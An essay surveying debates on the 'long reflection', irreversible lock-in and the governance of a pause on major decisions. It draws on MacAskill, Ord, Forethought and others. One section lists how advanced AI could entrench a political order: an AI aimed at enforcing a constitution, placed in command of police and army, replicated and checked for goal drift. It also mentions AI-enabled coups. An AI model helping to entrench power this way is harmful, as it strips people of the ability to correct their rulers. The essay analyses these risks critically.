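People have often been confidently wrong about morality, which is the reason for reflecting so long. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects 2018 interviews in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who devoted his life to such questions and still defended slavery. People today probably make mistakes just as bad, and if they settled other galaxies now, they would take those mistakes with them. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested a million years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its history as seven hours of an 80-year life. But a person who thinks for seven hours also benefits from the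 decision, while most of the more than 300 generations living through those 10,000 years would never see the result, so their lives would have to be good in the meantime.

More recent estimates are much shorter. Torges (2026) reports in *How long is the long reflection?* that people in the field now take seriously the idea that a few weeks or months would be enough, because AI could do so much of the thinking. Torges objects that AI can speed up learning but not changes in what people value. A superintelligence might establish in an afternoon which animals feel pain, but a farmer who has raised pigs for thirty years may need much longer to care. If the process took only weeks, people would mostly be accepting the AI's conclusions. In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply the arguments and leave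 the judgments to people, at least for a very long time.

### Ordinary life while people decide

Ord guessed that the reflection should last "centuries (or more)", but he wanted ordinary life to continue during it. He compared it to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists pursued projects over several centuries while everyone else carried on with their lives. MichaelA explains that people would have to avoid only steps that might be major, irreversible mistakes. A family could still move house, change religion, start a business or try a new medicine, and a government could still raise taxes and lower them again.

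The restrictions would mostly cover things nobody can do yet, such as settling other stars or giving an AI permanent command of an army. Some would affect private life. For example, parents might not be allowed to alter their children's brains to make their beliefs permanent. People might also have to limit the number of digital minds from the start, because a society that had created a billion conscious digital beings could not become all-human again without killing or exiling them.

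Viatopia would not bring back paid work, since MacAskill expects abundance and far more powerful technology than exists now. It would also need new rules to limit how long rulers hold power, as death does today. Each patient could reverse a treatment for ageing by stopping it, but a ruler who never aged might never leave office, so strict term limits would become much more important than they are now.

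*The long reflection as the great stagnation* predicts a harsher life. It cites a suggestion in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* that international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the others. Under such rules, the essay argues, the United States might have to end immigration at once because it is already so powerful. The essay also warns that a ban on settling space could eventually stop economic growth. People could then gain only at others' expense, and they would use moral arguments mainly to claim a bigger share.

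Growth would have to stop during a very long reflection anyway. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, an economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The objection matters more for a reflection of a few centuries, when settlers in space could still have relieved shortages on Earth. The essay's other objection is that people think less clearly when their mistakes have no consequences for them. A university department can be wrong for decades without the losses a company suffers when it misjudges its customers. That is a reasonable warning about committees of philosophers, but competition is an unreliable guide to morality, since slave plantations were often very profitable.

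### What makes a change permanent

People can fail to reverse a change for three different reasons.

Reversing a choice may be physically impossible. Nobody can bring back an extinct species without its DNA. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun's energy output over less than a minute could send a one-kilogram probe towards each of about 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. If people changed their minds a year after the launch, a radio signal would take 99 years to catch up with the probes. If the probes did not respond, no spacecraft travelling at the same speed could catch them.

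Sometimes people could reverse a change but don't want to. Hardly anyone wants smallpox back, which is no cause for concern. But a dictator with advanced technology could design citizens who loved the regime. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, points out that such a dictator would not need secret police. Those citizens would look as content as people who are glad smallpox is gone. But people came to oppose smallpox by experiencing it, while the citizens would never have had a chance to form a different opinion of their ruler.

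In other cases, many people want to reverse a change but those in power prevent them. North Koreans can't vote out the Kim family, although removing it is physically possible. The rulers could also change course, so MacAskill is wary of defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which counts a feature of society as locked in from the moment when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. By that definition, a society can keep changing every year and still be locked in, if nearly all its remaining possible futures lead to similar outcomes.

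Each kind of irreversible change needs a different precaution. People have to forbid a launch before it happens and limit a ruler's power while they still can. They might protect a society from designed contentment by banning anyone from choosing another person's values, but parents and schools already shape children's values, so it would be hard to say what the ban should cover.

### How AI could make an order last

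Governments have usually changed because rulers died, successors disagreed with them, soldiers refused orders, or rivals invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. Forethought summarises how a dominant world power could use it to make a constitution last:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
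2. Give that AI control of the police and the army, or train every military and police AI to obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. Regularly restart an original copy and use it to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. The copies would make accidental loss very unlikely. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in 10²⁰. The copies would not protect the constitution from a flaw they all shared.

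Alignment makes this possible, as it does an AI-enabled coup, because nobody could trust an AI to guard a constitution for centuries without a reliable way to give it a lasting goal. Other technologies would help. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention AI surveillance and lie detectors that find dissenters, and treaties that AI systems keep enforcing even after both sides regret signing them. Longer lives would also help rulers keep power. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, police and army with the copies. At technological maturity, no new invention would upset the rulers' plans. Outsiders might not be able to upset them either if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, because whoever settled each system first could keep it indefinitely.

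### The half-life of a political order

Suppose a political order has the same chance *p* of ending each year. Its half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having ended, is

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.69 / *p*

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | practically zero |
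| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 99% | 90% |

A social order with a 1% chance of ending each year would probably end within a human lifetime, while one with a 0.001% chance would probably last several times longer than recorded history.

To get from the top row to the bottom one, rulers would have to deal with nearly every threat they face. Suppose the 1% consists of a 0.4% chance that a successor abandons the order, a 0.4% chance of revolt and a 0.2% chance of conquest. If AI removed the first two risks, conquest alone would still limit the half-life to about 350 years. A lock-in would be most worrying under a world government, because it would have no foreign conqueror to fear.

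The rulers' chance of losing power need not stay constant either. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If their yearly chance of losing power started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, they would have a 90% chance of ruling forever. This is the same calculation as Ord's for existential security, with years instead of centuries, so gradual improvements in security can protect a tyranny just as they can protect humanity.

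Nobody knows whether AI could bring the chance down to 0.001%. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls the part about stability "pretty hand-wavy". No past society has been that stable, but past rulers all had to rely on people, who aged and could change their minds, so their failures are weaker evidence about rulers who would rely on machines. Even a half-life of 700 years would matter to anyone living under a bad regime.

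### Who would enforce the pause

One of MichaelA's readers asked how anyone could stop a single group from taking an irreversible step, and suspected it would take a totalitarian world government. MichaelA replied that nobody had a detailed answer, but that people would need much of the answer anyway to survive long enough to reflect. A system that can stop any laboratory from releasing a pandemic pathogen could probably also stop an unauthorised launch to another star. But whoever ran it, whether a council or a night-watchman AI, would have the kind of power that makes lock-in possible.

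MacAskill wants to divide that power. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he said that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five countries building it together were unlikely all to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, there would be a 0.03% chance that all five did and a 67% chance that at least one did. The risks are not really independent, since the same technology would tempt leaders in all five countries. Because one member could well become authoritarian, the others would have to be able to restrain it. MacAskill expects the members to insist from the start that their shared AI must not help anyone stage a coup. Wiblin added that such a project would also have to get rid of its competitors, which looks like a perfect opportunity for a power grab.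 MacAskill admitted that there was "a huge tension", but his main claim is that a coalition would be safer than a project run by the United States alone.

MacAskill (2025) doesn't think governments need to agree to centuries of waiting at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he suggests that the leading country pause its AI development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause for another month, and later for longer, with better advice each time. Alternatively, that country could invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after superintelligence. If the delegates needed more time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

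A one-month pause is short enough that the leader could keep its lead without anyone else's agreement. One commenter warned that people who want faster progress would see the first month as the start of a permanent halt, and MacAskill's openness about his hopes gives them good reason to. Another commenter thought that a series of ever longer constitutions looked like gradual lock-in, like the rulers who secure 10 years, then 20, then 40. Whether a temporary arrangement becomes permanent depends on what happens when nobody acts. If countries must agree to renew the pause, any of them can end it by refusing. If they must agree to end it, those who benefit from it can prolong it by blocking agreement.

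### Whether keeping options open is itself a lock-in

A permanent ban on permanent choices would contradict itself. Ord considered resolving this by making the minimisation of lock-in the only thing people lock in. He then suggested a softer approach, in which people could leave even drastic options available but delay them or require a large supermajority, as many constitutions do for amendments.

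Suppose settling other galaxies required approval in three independent votes, held fifty years apart. A bad plan with a 20% chance of winning each vote would win all three less than 1% of the time, while a good plan with a 90% chance of winning each would succeed 73% of the time. The rule would stop a much larger share of bad plans than good ones, but it would delay every good plan by at least a century.

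In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared this approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions instead of a particular outcome. But a process can entrench its designers' mistakes. The US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the slave trade before 1808, and Americans ended slavery only after a civil war.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter wanted viatopia "all the way down", with no final answer even after aeons. Ord, by contrast, thinks people could take each bold step once they were confident enough about the broad shape of their goal, without first settling every question in ethics.

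Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, questions the value of keeping options open. He argues that if careful, well-meaning people end up in control of the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The greater danger is that something irreversible happens before such people have any control. This is a strong argument against leaving every hard question to wiser descendants, who may never exist. It also supports MacAskill's view that some safeguards have to come early.

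### Whether anyone wants to reflect

In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) accepts that most people are "satisficers", who are content once their main needs are met and don't try to make their own lives as good as possible, let alone the distant future. Arel thinks this could make viatopia easier to achieve, because if AI made everyone comfortable, few would object to slowing the most dangerous technologies while medicine and education sped up. Some of Forethought's readers were more doubtful. One complained that the "we" who are supposed to hold this great discussion do not exist, because most people are unwilling or unable to have it and the rest cannot agree.

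Ord does not expect everyone to take part. When the 80,000 Hours podcast asked him whether the long reflection would just turn into politics, he replied that political debate today is very poor. He wanted conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflected who happened to be strong at the time.

People don't need to enjoy philosophy to accept a few prohibitions. Since 1961, the Antarctic Treaty has frozen seven countries' territorial claims without deciding who is right, and few people object. Getting people to accept the results of a reflection would be much harder. If a few thousand scholars announced after two centuries that humanity should fill the galaxy with blissful digital minds, or should never leave Earth, billions of people who had taken no part would have little reason to agree. MacAskill once suggested that a compromise might be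 enough, with some of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and much of the rest to pure bliss. That would be easier to accept, since no group would have to win the argument.

### Whether competition would end it

The Antarctic Treaty has survived partly because nobody could make much money by breaking it. But the rewards for breaking a pause on irreversible choices could be enormous, since the first country to claim the resources of space might keep them forever. Arel concedes that a country trying to build viatopia alone could become uncompetitive, and concludes that building it would require international agreement.

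Caution also puts a society at a disadvantage in the short run. Suppose a technology makes its users much richer but carries a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity. A group that uses it for thirty years has a 97% chance of avoiding disaster, and by then will be far richer than its more careful neighbours. Over a thousand years, the chance of disaster rises to 63%. To prevent that, the neighbours would have to stop the group early, while it still had a good safety record.

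The economist Hanson (2021) rejects the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* traces the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson has no strong wish to steer the distant future by what people value now. Someone with that outlook can accept whatever competition produces. Supporters of the long reflection also doubt today's values, so they want more time. They see no reason to expect competition to improve on those values, because it rewards whatever spreads fastest.

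The technology that makes lock-in so worrying may also be the best hope for holding rivals to a pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build their automated armies to refuse to help break a treaty, in a way that each country could verify. The treaty could expire after thirty years unless both countries renewed it, so that it wouldn't bind their descendants forever. But the country that was ahead by then would have the least reason to renew it.
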